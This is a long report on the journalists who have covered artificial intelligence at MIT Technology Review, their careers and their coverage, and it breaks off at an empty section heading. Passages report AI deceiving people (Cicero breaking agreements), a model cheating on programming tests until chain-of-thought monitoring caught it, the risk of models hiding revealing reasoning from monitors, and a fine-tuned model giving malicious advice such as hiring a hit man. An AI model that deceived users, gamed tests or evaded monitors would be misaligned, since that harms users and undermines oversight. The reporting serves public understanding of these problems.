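# The journalists who have covered AI at MIT Technology Review

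## The magazine, its editors and who counts as the AI desk

MIT Technology Review is an American magazine about new technologies and their effects on business, politics and everyday life. It was founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1899 and now produces six print issues a year, along with a website, newsletters and conferences. Since the 2010s its staff has included journalists who mainly cover artificial intelligence, among them Will Knight, Karen Hao, Will Douglas Heaven, Melissa Heikkilä, James O'Donnell and Grace Huckins. Some mostly explain research, while others examine companies or investigate how governments and firms use AI on people.

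The publisher, Technology Review, Inc., is a nonprofit corporation wholly owned by MIT. The ownership notice in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the January/February 2026 issue, says the corporation is independent and that MIT does not always share the views in its publications. The two are still closely tied. Martin Schmidt, then MIT's provost, chaired the board when MIT Technology Review's *Our mission* went online in the early 2020s. The magazine also earns money from the industry it covers. The same January/February issue carried advertisements for the AI services of Infosys, an Indian technology company, and for the magazine's own AI conference. Its masthead lists the sales staff and the makers of custom content separately from the journalists.

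A journalist's beat is the subject he or she follows over time, and a desk is a group of editors and reporters who share a beat. MIT Technology Review's masthead has no heading for an AI desk, so this report uses the term for the staff whose job titles name AI and the editors and reporters who regularly work with them on AI stories.

The AI beat is broad. Roush (2025), in *MIT Tech Review seeks an AI reporter*, reproduced the magazine's job advertisement on Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists and their employers. The magazine wanted one reporter to cover company news, technical advances, legislation and abuses of the technology. It also required the ability to cut through hype.

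### Counting the desk

Job titles give a rough measure of the desk's size. An undated staff list from Gideon Lichfield's editorship (December 2017 to March 2021) has one AI specialist, Karen Hao. The magazine's later *Our Team* page has two, Hao (senior reporter) and Heaven (senior editor). The January/February 2026 masthead has three, Heaven, O'Donnell (senior reporter for AI and hardware) and Huckins (reporter).

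Neither of the Lichfield lists is dated. Both probably predate July 2020, because neither includes Amy Nordrum, who joined as a commissioning editor that month, according to MIT Solve's *Amy Nordrum*, though staff pages can lag behind hirings. *Our mission* does include Nordrum, and it still has Lichfield as editor in chief and Hao and Heaven as the AI specialists, so it must date from between July 2020 and March 2021. The list with Hao alone most likely dates from between Knight's departure in 2019 and Heaven's arrival.

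Because of that gap, the number of AI specialists did not rise steadily from one to three. The magazine had two while Knight and Hao overlapped, later had one, and had three by early 2026, only one more than in the Lichfield years. By then AI had become the largest single subject by title. Of the ten senior editors and reporters who covered the news or a field of technology, three had AI in their titles, compared with two each for biomedicine and for climate and energy.

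Job titles don't identify everyone who writes about AI for the magazine. In the January/February 2026 issue, Heaven wrote three pieces. Edd Gent wrote the feature on AI coding tools, editor at large David Rotman wrote about AI in the search for new materials, and Arthur Holland Michel covered drones and automated targeting in European defense. Of these last three, only Rotman was on the masthead. Counting every such byline would make the desk nearly as large as the magazine, so the definition includes only people who write about AI regularly.

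Eileen Guo and Rhiannon Williams belong to the AI desk in the wider sense. *Our mission* lists Guo as senior reporter for tech policy, ethics and social issues, and by 2026 she was senior reporter for features and investigations. Neither title mentions AI, but she has reported some of the magazine's main investigations of AI systems. Williams is a news reporter who often covers AI as part of the day's general news. Guo belongs more firmly because her AI work consists of long projects on the subject.

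Caiwei Chen is a third such case. *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* (Roush, 2025) announced her appointment to cover technology in China. She came from Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West. Anyone on her beat will write about Chinese AI companies, but the beat covers Chinese technology in general, so she is only marginally part of the AI desk.

### The people and their dates

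The table covers the specialists, the boundary cases and the four editors who have had most to do with the desk. "By" marks the earliest confirmed date for someone whose exact start date is unclear. For people who have not left, the fourth column gives the latest evidence that they were on staff.

| Journalist | Title | Arrived | Left, or latest evidence | Previous employer | Next employer | Main focus |
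|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Simonite | Senior editor, IT; later led Silicon Valley coverage | By 2013 | Left 2017 | New Scientist | Wired | Software, hardware, technology companies |
| Will Knight | Senior editor for AI | By 2017 | Left 2019 | New Scientist | Wired | Machine learning and robots |
| Karen Hao | Senior reporter, later senior editor, AI | 2018 | Left 30 March 2022 | Quartz | The Wall Street Journal | Ethics and social impact of AI |
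| Will Douglas Heaven | Senior editor for AI | By mid-2020 | On staff September 2026 | New Scientist; BBC's Future Now | — | AI research and the people behind it |
| Melissa Heikkilä | Senior reporter, AI | 2022 | Left about January 2025 | Politico | Financial Times | AI research and its effects on society |
| James O'Donnell | Senior reporter, AI | By 2024 | On staff October 2026 | FRONTLINE (fellowship) | — | AI companies, policing, war, surveillance |
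| Grace Huckins | Reporter, AI | By December 2025 | On staff September 2026 | Freelance | — | AI research and risk |
| Eileen Guo | Senior reporter, features and investigations | By March 2021 | On staff December 2025 | Freelance | — | Investigations |
| Rhiannon Williams | Reporter, news | March 2022 | On staff December 2025 | The i newspaper | — | News; The Download |
| Caiwei Chen | Reporter, China | January 2025 | On staff December 2025 | Rest of World | — | Chinese technology |
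| Gideon Lichfield | Editor in chief | December 2017 | Left March 2021 | Quartz | Wired | Whole magazine |
| Mat Honan | Editor in chief | August 2021 | On staff October 2026 | BuzzFeed News | — | Whole magazine |
| Niall Firth | News editor, later executive editor, newsroom | By mid-2020 | On staff December 2025 | New Scientist | — | News, then the newsroom |
| Mary Beth Griggs | Science editor | By December 2025 | On staff December 2025 | The Verge | — | AI, biotechnology and climate reporters |

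Staff pages from the Lichfield years list Hao as a senior reporter, but Talking Biz News called her the "senior artificial intelligence editor" when it reported her departure. *Karen Hao*, a profile by the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, also describes her as a former senior editor for AI. She was evidently promoted during her last year or so, while Heaven held a nearly identical title.

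The evidence of who still worked at the magazine in late 2026 is uneven. Among the reporters, it is strongest for O'Donnell. On 8 October 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, described him as senior AI reporter and announced that he would interview Samuel King, a Stanford doctoral student who had used AI to design viruses, at a live event on 16 October. Heaven and Huckins were at work in September, when they answered subscribers' questions in MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* ("Will AI Destroy Humanity?"), a translation of an article from the American edition. For Guo, Williams and Firth, the latest evidence is the masthead, whose page files are dated 2 December 2025. It is a year old, so it doesn't show whether they are still there.

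Simonite, Knight, Heaven and Firth had all previously worked at New Scientist, the British weekly. Simonite had spent five years there writing and editing technology news, by his own account in EmTech MIT's *Tom Simonite*, a 2013 conference profile. Heaven had been its chief technology editor and also has a doctorate in computer science, according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Douglas Heaven*. Outside AI, Jessica Hamzelou came to the biomedicine beat after more than 12 years at New Scientist, Talking Biz News reported. Recruits from New Scientist already know how to turn a research paper into a story for general readers. Hao and Heikkilä had different backgrounds. Hao had been a reporter and data scientist at Quartz, a business news site, and Heikkilä had covered AI policy for Politico in London and Brussels, according to Slush's *Melissa Heikkilä*, a profile from a startup conference.

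People who left went to larger or more commercial newsrooms. Simonite, Knight and Lichfield went to Wired, Hao joined The Wall Street Journal to cover American and Chinese technology companies, and Heikkilä joined the Financial Times. Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor* recorded Simonite's next move, after he had covered AI and launched an AI newsletter at Wired. Three people with AI job titles left the magazine in about six years, which is a lot for a desk of two or three. Each departure removed a good part of its AI coverage at once, and what it covered next depended heavily on the next person's interests.

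### What the editors decide

An editor in chief chooses what kinds of stories the magazine pursues, which positions it creates and how it presents the results. When MIT Technology Review hired Honan in 2021, Talking Biz News described the job as leading the editorial direction of the website, podcasts, newsletters, print magazine and new formats. Editors below that level assign and edit the stories. Outsiders rarely see those choices, so they have to infer any one editor's effect on AI coverage from indirect evidence such as job titles, special projects and letters to readers.

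Lichfield came from general and business journalism. He spent 16 years at The Economist and then helped found Quartz, according to MIT Technology Review's *Gideon Lichfield*, and he was also a fellow at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. The staff lists from his time fit that background. *Our Team* lists a senior editor for policy and ethics and a senior reporter for "humans and technology". The later *Our mission* also lists a senior editor for digital culture, and Guo in her post covering ethics and social issues. The magazine's stated purpose in those years was to "make technology a greater force for good" by improving the decisions people make about it. MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao* describes her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good, which suited this aim well. It is unclear whether Lichfield chose that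 focus for her or let her pursue it.

Honan joined on 17 August 2021 from BuzzFeed News, where he and his teams had won several awards, including a Pulitzer Prize that year. By January 2026 the posts for policy and ethics, humans and technology, and digital culture had gone from the masthead. Amanda Silverman was now editor for features and investigations, and Guo was the senior reporter in that field. The magazine had stopped treating ethics as a separate beat, though it had not retreated from social questions, which investigations can also address. Its stated purpose had changed too. In the older statement the magazine promised to improve technology, while according to the 2026 masthead its reporting exists "to prepare you for what's coming next".

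Honan's fullest recent statement of his approach is his letter in the January/February 2026 issue. He wrote that the 2010s made it easy to be cynical about the technology industry, and that the general mood had shifted from optimism to skepticism. He agreed with much of the criticism. He said technology can be a force for good but also a factory for hype and harmful ideas, and that the magazine tries to approach it with "curious skepticism" and sometimes with awe. Because the letter introduces the magazine's annual list of ten breakthrough technologies, which calls for some enthusiasm, it can be read as a request for more wonder rather than more doubt.

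The AI coverage of the same months leaned toward doubt, and ten months of such pieces look like an editorial line. In December 2025 the magazine published *Hype Correction*, a package of articles intended to compare the industry's promises with what AI could actually do. Heaven's column in the January issue criticized AI boosters who "hype first and think later", and the issue closed with the AI Hype Index, a recurring and openly subjective guide to the latest excitement. In October 2026 the magazine was still pointing readers to articles arguing that large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) do not reason, and that AI might be slower to improve itself than some expect.

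Journalists on the desk could hold this line in different ways. Huckins told the subscribers in September 2026 that AI was unlikely to kill everyone, but that the pessimists' forecasts about its abilities had proved disturbingly accurate. Heaven dismissed the idea of human extinction by AI more flatly.

*The State of AI*, a series that the magazine made with the Financial Times in late 2025, broadened the magazine's AI coverage, dealing more with power, money and daily life than with how the technology works. Each installment was a conversation between a writer from the magazine and one from the newspaper. Heaven discussed the world of 2030 with Tim Bradshaw, the newspaper's global technology correspondent. Chen took part in an exchange about China, and Guo discussed chatbots and privacy with Heikkilä, who had been on the magazine's own AI desk a year earlier. The magazine drew on reporters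 without AI in their titles as readily as on its specialists, which suggests that the subject had grown too large for the AI desk alone.

The print magazine has meanwhile moved closer to the hopeful part of Honan's letter. Newsroom America reported that a new print editor, who joined in spring 2026, used her first letter, in October, to introduce an issue about seemingly impossible ideas. She dedicated the issue to people with "the audacity to try", though it also covered harms, including AI that encourages dangerous behavior in its users.

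Firth and Griggs work closer to the stories, and less is known about what either has changed. Firth was news editor under Lichfield and had become executive editor for the newsroom by December 2025. Like Heaven and most of the other senior editors on that masthead, he had served under both editors in chief, and he and Heaven gave the AI coverage some continuity while its reporters came and went. Griggs ran the science desk at The Verge, a technology news site, before she became science editor. She oversees the reporters on AI, biotechnology and climate change, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mary Beth Griggs*, which places AI among the sciences. A business publication would more likely group it with technology companies and markets, under an editor with different instincts about what makes a story.

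### Rhiannon Williams and The Download

Many regular readers first meet the magazine's AI coverage in The Download, its weekday newsletter on technology in general. Charlotte Jee wrote it for several years while also reporting news, and then became news editor, according to MIT Technology Review's *Charlotte Jee*. Rhiannon Williams followed her as the newsletter's writer. Roush (2022), in *MIT Tech Review hires Williams as a reporter*, announced that Williams would start on 21 March, nine days before Hao's last day. Williams had been technology correspondent at the i, a British newspaper, and before that a technology reporter at the Telegraph. SXSW London's undated festival profile, *Rhiannon Williams*, describes her as both the writer of The Download and a news reporter.

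The newsletter combines the magazine's own stories with selected reporting from other outlets. An edition that Newsroom America summarized on 20 November 2026 shows how much of the general technology news now concerns AI. It led with the dismissal of the US national cyber director after a series of outages, and warned that AI agents could cause more. It then covered US approval for the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, the damage AI answers were doing to Google's search advertising, and Apple's plans for an AI agent. It credited each item to the outlet that reported it. The writer contributes by choosing and ordering the items, and a reader who sees nothing else from the magazine sees AI as one of several forces in politics and business.

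Williams's own AI stories are mostly short reports on new studies. *AI systems are getting better at tricking us* (2024) covered a review of cases of AI systems deceiving people. One was Cicero, Meta's program for the strategy game Diplomacy, which broke agreements with other players although Meta had meant it to be honest. *AI can do a better job of persuading people than we do* (2025) described an experiment in online debate, where the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few personal details about the person it was debating. Later that year, *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot* reported on a study of an online community of people with AI partners. Many members had started using the chatbot for something else.

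## Explaining how AI works and what it can do

Most articles about AI research begin with a paper, or with a conversation with the scientists who wrote it. The reporter has to work out what the researchers did, explain it in plain language and judge how much it matters. Scientists are usually glad to talk about their results, so access is easier than when reporting on a company, as Hao did in her 2020 profile of OpenAI. But scientists also have the most reason to think their results are important, and a reporter who depends on them can easily report their hopes as findings.

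MIT Technology Review's page for Will Knight, its former senior editor for AI, lists a July 2019 story headlined "Instead of practicing, this AI mastered chess by reading about it". The program, SentiMATE, had learned to rate moves from the tone of written commentary on chess games. Its developers reported that it beat opponents that moved at random and another program that looked only one move ahead, which is a long way from mastering chess. The idea was clever and worth a story, and reporters seldom write their own headlines, but this one would have given readers the wrong impression of what the program could do.

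### Will Knight and systems that nobody can explain

Knight joined the magazine in 2008, and Talking Biz News listed his subjects as machine learning, automated driving and robotics. His best-known feature, *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), dealt with a problem common to all three, the difficulty of explaining a deep learning system's results. Engineers can trace an ordinary program's mistake to a line of code because they wrote its rules. Deep learning passes data through many layers of simulated neurons, without anyone writing the rules. Training repeatedly compares the program's output with the right answer and adjusts a huge number of connections until the errors shrink. What the program learns is spread across all those connections, so engineers can learn almost nothing by reading them one at a time.

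Knight opened with an experimental car from the chipmaker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a human driver. If it had hit a tree, its makers might not have been able to find out why. He then described Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It was good at predicting disease, and surprisingly good at anticipating schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. The researchers did not know how it did this. Knight argued that not understanding such systems would matter more as they began to influence medical treatment, loans and military decisions, where the people affected might want a reason and might be legally entitled to one.

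He also described attempts to explain a network's decisions. Carlos Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, had a method that picks out the words or parts of an image that most influenced a particular decision. Its explanations are short and readable, but they simplify what the network did and may leave out something important. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying for a range of similar projects.

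Knight himself raised a fair objection to all this, which is that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials show that they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Knight that a machine which explains itself no better than a person does shouldn't be trusted. That seems too strict for a program like Deep Patient, whose predictions doctors can check against what later happens to patients. Knight's argument is stronger where failures are rare and serious, since ordinary testing may never find them. He returned to this problem in October 2019, in one of his last stories for the magazine, about how easily an enemy could fool military AI. In one of his examples, a team at the Chinese company Tencent put small stickers on a road and caused a Tesla to steer toward the wrong lane, a weakness that driving on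 normal roads would never have exposed.

In *China's AI Awakening* (2017), Knight looked at government plans, companies and investors as well as laboratories, and argued that the West should copy China's enthusiasm for AI instead of fearing it. The piece opened with a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University beating Chinese players at an exhibition on the island of Hainan. The Chinese government had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Plans and exhibitions are weak evidence of technical strength, but in July 2019 Knight reported on stronger evidence, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing that could run two quite different kinds of neural network at once. Its designers demonstrated the chip by using it to balance and steer a bicycle.

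By then much of Knight's work was about fake video. In August 2019 he profiled Hao Li, a computer scientist who made some of the most convincing deepfakes (videos in which AI replaces or alters a person's face) and had started helping to detect them. A month later he reported that Facebook was making its own deepfakes with paid actors so that researchers could train detectors on them. In these stories Knight treated the scientists as responsible for what they had made, which is harder to do in a piece that only explains a paper. He could also be blunt about robots, as in another story from that August, headlined "Toyota is giving robot helpers more brains, but they'll still suck for a while."

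Tom Simonite, the magazine's San Francisco bureau chief until 2017, covered some of the same research from inside large technology companies. His feature *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) followed Yann LeCun's group at Facebook as it tried to apply deep learning to language.

### Will Douglas Heaven, from GPT-3 to "the new biologists"

The field turned next to language, and Heaven arrived in time to cover it. He has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and, according to his short MIT Technology Review biography, knows what it's like to work with robots. In July 2020 he wrote about GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI that could produce passable stories, essays and computer code from a short prompt. In the headline he called it both "shockingly good" and "completely mindless." He explained that GPT-3 had absorbed a huge amount of internet text and was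 very good at recombining it, without understanding any of it. Evidence for this was easy to find at the time. That same month, for example, the programmer Kevin Lacker got GPT-3 to answer that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

GPT-3 encouraged talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meaning a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Heaven's feature on the subject, in October 2020, had the subtitle "Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?" He found that researchers disagreed about what the term meant and when AGI might arrive. Some wanted a machine that could learn any task a person can, while others thought human intelligence was too specialized to be called general. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say how near AGI is, and a company can change what it counts as AGI. Heaven has continued to cover the subject, and was a guest on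 an hour-long discussion of it on Science Friday, an American radio program. By October 2025 he was calling AGI "the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time". He meant that its believers keep postponing the date without losing faith, and that they treat doubters as people who haven't yet seen the truth.

His January 2026 feature, "The new biologists", is about researchers with a more modest aim, which is to understand what goes on inside existing models. MIT Technology Review described them as scientists who study large language models "as if they were aliens instead of computer programs". The comparison with biology follows from the problem in Knight's feature. Since nobody designed the connections in a model, researchers examine it much as they would an animal. They watch which parts are active when it does something, then interfere with those parts to see what changes.

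Heaven explained two ways of doing this. In the first, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look directly at a model's internal activity. A single simulated neuron usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activity of the first while using only a few of its own units at a time. This limit tends to make each unit represent one recognizable idea. In 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers increased the unit's activity, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. They have since learned to follow chains of such units from a question to its answer.

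The second method, chain-of-thought monitoring, is much simpler. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps or have another model read them. OpenAI caught a model cheating on programming tests this way, because it had written down what it was about to do. The written steps are easier to follow than the network's internal activity, but they are an incomplete record of it, and a model trained to make its steps look good may stop writing the revealing parts.

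The most striking case in the feature is a model trained on insecure code. In research first reported in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. All the examples were about programming, but the model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of ordinary questions. In one answer, which MIT Technology Review featured on its contents page, the model recommended hiring a hit man to kill one's spouse and added, "Think of it as self-care."

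Betley's team also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That model learned to write the same bad code but did not turn malicious elsewhere, so the code itself can't have been the whole cause. OpenAI researchers then looked inside the model and found units associated with unpleasant characters, like those in the fiction and internet text that models are trained on. Training on the insecure code had made those units more active, so the model behaved like a villain in general. A small amount of further training on good examples largely undid the change.

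"Aliens" is an odd comparison for Heaven, who had called GPT-3 mindless. It describes the researchers' method well, but it also suggests that the models have purposes, which the experiments don't establish. Most of the scientists he relied on work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, companies that benefit if the public believes their models can be understood and corrected. He also reported the limits of the methods, including how little of any model the researchers have explained so far.

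Heaven's main example in his column on AI boosters, in the same issue, was from October 2025. An OpenAI scientist announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website listing these problems pointed out that "unsolved" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Heaven thought this was useful, and blamed the false version on social media, where a scientist can announce a breakthrough to a large audience before anyone has checked it.

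### Grace Huckins and what people can learn from machines

Huckins studied neuroscience at Stanford. In 2023, before joining the staff, Huckins wrote a long feature about whether a machine could be conscious, and how anyone could test for it when scientists don't agree on what produces consciousness in people. Another long feature, in June 2025, covered AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. It opened with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading programs helped wipe out about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Huckins used the crash to explain that agents are both useful and dangerous because they act before a person has had time to check. Huckins writes less than Heaven about the industry's claims and more about what follows if the systems work.

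An article from late November 2026 returned to Knight's subject. Newsroom America tagged it with Huckins's name and described its topic as whether scientists can ever understand what neural networks learn. Some researchers had warned of a "dystopia of future science", presumably one in which machines make correct predictions that no one can understand. Others were trying to teach people the ideas that AI systems had found on their own.

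The article's tags include AlphaZero and Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, so it probably drew on an experiment that Kim helped to run. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it had learned chess concepts that people don't know. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity on the lines of play it chose with its activity on those it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Then they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated each pattern, together with AlphaZero's moves. When tested on new positions of the same kind, all four did better than they had before seeing the examples.

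Four players are too few to measure the effect well, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the experiment goes further than the explanations in Knight's 2017 feature, because the participants could use what they had learned. But chess is a favorable case, since Schut and colleagues knew from AlphaZero's wins that its unfamiliar ideas were good. A biologist whose neural network finds a pattern in patients' records would need to run experiments to learn whether the pattern means anything.

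### Could AI kill everyone?

In September 2026 the two current specialists gave different answers about the risk of human extinction from AI. The issue had drawn public attention that month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people viewed Coxon's post more than 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, then publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

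The magazine held a 30-minute online discussion in the middle of the month for subscribers, who sent in more questions than there was time for, so the specialists answered some in writing. The introduction to the written answers, in MIT Technology Review Japan's translation, names only Heaven and Huckins as answering. Huckins signed the first reply to "Am I going to die?", so the second, which disagrees with it, must be Heaven's.

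Huckins began by saying that everyone dies eventually and that AI could well be the cause for some. Drones equipped with AI were already killing people in Ukraine, and Huckins expected cyberattacks on hospitals to kill people soon. Huckins thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone. But a group of people whom Huckins described as eccentric and undeniably knowledgeable about AI had been warning of it for years, and many of their forecasts had come true, including those about how capable the systems would become and how hard it would be to make them do what people want. Huckins added that this didn't prove their worst predictions but was reason enough to take them seriously.

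Heaven thought AI's risk to any one person was greater than zero. He could imagine a swarm of AI agents attacking power or water systems, someone using AI to design a new disease, or an economic collapse leading to war and famine. He thought such disasters were possible but unlikely. He said AI could not kill everybody, and that the scenarios in which it could belonged to apocalyptic science fiction.

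The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Huckins gave weight to the forecasters' record. That is reasonable when nobody can observe the event itself, but a fair assessment would also count failed forecasts, and Huckins named no specific forecasts, successful or failed. Being right about how fast AI would improve also doesn't make someone right about what a very capable system would do. Heaven looked instead for how the event could happen. His examples give him some support, because an epidemic or a famine can kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors. But Hubinger worries about a system more capable than people that keeps acting against them, and so doesn't stop where an epidemic would. To rule that out, Heaven would need to show that nobody will build such a system, or that people could always stop it.

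Heaven's confidence fits his earlier work. In May 2023 he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and had come to fear the technology. A month later he wrote a skeptical article about how the fear of extinction had become "the biggest meme in AI". The magazine's package on AI hype also included a set of interviews with Hinton and others who remain worried. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in Obsolete by the same interviewer, introduces them.

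### How the desk's judgments have held up

Huckins's point about forecasts also applies to journalists. Those on the AI desk have often told readers what AI could not do, and some of those statements are now old enough to check.

The coverage most clearly failed to anticipate progress in language. In a 2016 feature, *AI's Language Problem*, Knight wrote that machines that truly understood language would be extremely useful, but that nobody knew how to build them. This was the common view among researchers, and he reported it accurately. Four years later, GPT-3 could write passable prose. Heaven also described GPT-3 accurately, but he treated its silly mistakes as signs of what such systems inherently lacked, and later models built on much the same principle stopped making them. Those models may still be "mindless", but calling them that did not help readers predict what they would be able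 to do.

The column on the Erdős problems has a more mixed record. Heaven was right that the October 2025 announcement was false. But in January 2026, the first cover month of the issue that carried his column, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle solved another of the problems, number 728. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, judged that they had done so more or less on their own. By the autumn, AI systems were proving far more famous results. A reader would have been right to conclude from the column that scientists should check before they announce, but wrong within weeks to conclude that AI was not about to do original mathematics.

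The magazine's more recent skepticism varies in quality. Newsroom America reported that in August 2026 the magazine published an article with the claim that models were improving quickly at puzzles but still had trouble with spatial and abstract reasoning. That claim concerns particular tasks at a particular time, and anyone can test it again in six months. In October the magazine was still promoting the argument that today's AI falls short of genuine reasoning. That argument is hard to reconcile with the original proofs AI systems produced that year, unless "genuine" reasoning means something other than getting from premises to a correct and new conclusion. A writer can defend such a definition, but the argument is then about the nature of thought, and readers can't learn from it what AI will be able to do next year.

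Knight's 2017 claim, which was more about people's understanding of AI than about AI's abilities, has held up best. Researchers can now find individual ideas inside a model and sometimes change its behavior by adjusting them. But they still can't fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, so Huckins could write about the same problem nine years later.

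## Reporting on AI companies and the people affected by their products

A journalist covering a research paper can check its method and result. Companies rarely publish anything comparable about how they make decisions, and someone who has had a bad experience with a product may have little to show beyond a few screenshots. The reporter has to gather evidence from interviews, internal documents and tests of the product. Many employees have signed agreements not to talk, so some of the best witnesses stay anonymous, and readers can't judge how much to trust them.

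Between 2018 and early 2025, Karen Hao and Melissa Heikkilä did most of the AI desk's reporting on AI companies and the people affected by their products. Hao wrote about decisions inside the companies, and later about workers and communities far from them. Heikkilä wrote more about people whose art, photographs and personal details had ended up in AI systems.

### Karen Hao on OpenAI, Google and Facebook

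In 2019 Hao proposed a profile of OpenAI to her editor, Niall Firth. Few people outside the field knew of the company then, and the AI Now Institute describes her as the first journalist to profile it. OpenAI let her spend three days at its San Francisco office. She also did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts.

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with an annual staff vote on when AGI would arrive. Half the lab thought it would probably arrive within 15 years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research, but in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Hao concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded its original openness. Employees described leaders who worried a great deal about secrecy, the company's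 image and staff loyalty.

Hao later published some of OpenAI's internal reaction to the article. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote to the staff that the article was clearly bad for the company, but not catastrophic. He thought it was fair to criticize OpenAI for not being what people took it to be, and suggested adjusting the public message. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, wrote on Twitter that the company should be more open.

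A reporter can find anonymous complaints about secrecy at almost any company, but the ones Hao reported about OpenAI were more convincing because they matched changes that anyone could see. Later events also supported her reporting. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition as one reason.

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google said she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. Two days later Hao, who had obtained the paper from Emily Bender, one of its authors, published a summary of it. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues warned about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and how easily readers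 mistake fluent output for understanding. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing both energy use and bias.

Once readers knew what the paper contained, they could judge Dean's complaint that it omitted relevant work. Such an omission is a fault, but authors usually fix it during review, so it hardly explains why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Hao followed up with a long interview in which Gebru described her last days at the company. The interview gave only Gebru's side, since Google's managers said little in public about their reasons.

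By then Hao was well into a similar story at Facebook. Ari Entin, who handled publicity for the company's AI work, had invited her in the spring of 2020 to take a closer look at it. She chose to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Facebook's Responsible AI team. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) drew on regular video calls with Quiñonero and an unspecified number of interviews with executives, current and former employees, and outside experts.

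Quiñonero had earlier helped spread machine learning throughout the company. Engineers trained models to predict which posts a user would like or share, tried each model on a small group of users, and discarded it if engagement (such as likes, comments and shares) fell too far. These models also favored outrageous posts, because people respond to such posts. In an internal presentation from 2016, a Facebook researcher said that 64% of the times people joined extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendations.

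Hao's main finding was that the Responsible AI team did not work on this problem. In August 2018 Donald Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook suppressed conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made algorithmic bias the team's priority. Hao obtained a full list of the company's other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, and confirmed that no team was responsible for changing the recommendation models to limit misinformation.

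Disagreement over what "fair" meant hampered even the work on bias. Under the team's guidelines, a fair detector flags misinformation wherever it occurs, so if conservatives post twice as much of it as liberals, they should lose twice as many posts. Members of the policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, wanted detectors to affect conservatives no more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had once blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason, even though it was noticeably reducing the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

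A Facebook spokesperson denied that the company's work on bias was meant to protect its growth or head off regulation, and said that several teams shared the work on misinformation. Kaplan's spokesperson denied any pattern of interference. The magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used the team's fairness tool. In their last interview, a month after the riot at the US Capitol, Hao pressed Quiñonero on whether algorithms had affected the spread of lies and hate speech, and he said he honestly did not know.

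The finding about the team's duties is solid because it rests on Facebook's own list. Hao's explanation that everything followed from Zuckerberg's desire for growth is an inference about motive, and he may well have had several. The claim that these models make people more polarized came partly from internal studies that outsiders could not check. Andrew Guess and colleagues later tested a related question with Meta's cooperation, in a study published in *Science* in 2023. They gave thousands of users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This weakens Hao's claim but does not refute it, since three months may be too short to undo the effects of years.

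Two weeks after the article's publication, a House committee put it in the record of a hearing on 25 March 2021 at which Zuckerberg testified. The committee did the same in December with another of her investigations, *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021), in which she reported that the two companies were paying millions of dollars to the operators of clickbait pages, including in Myanmar.

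### The series on AI and colonialism

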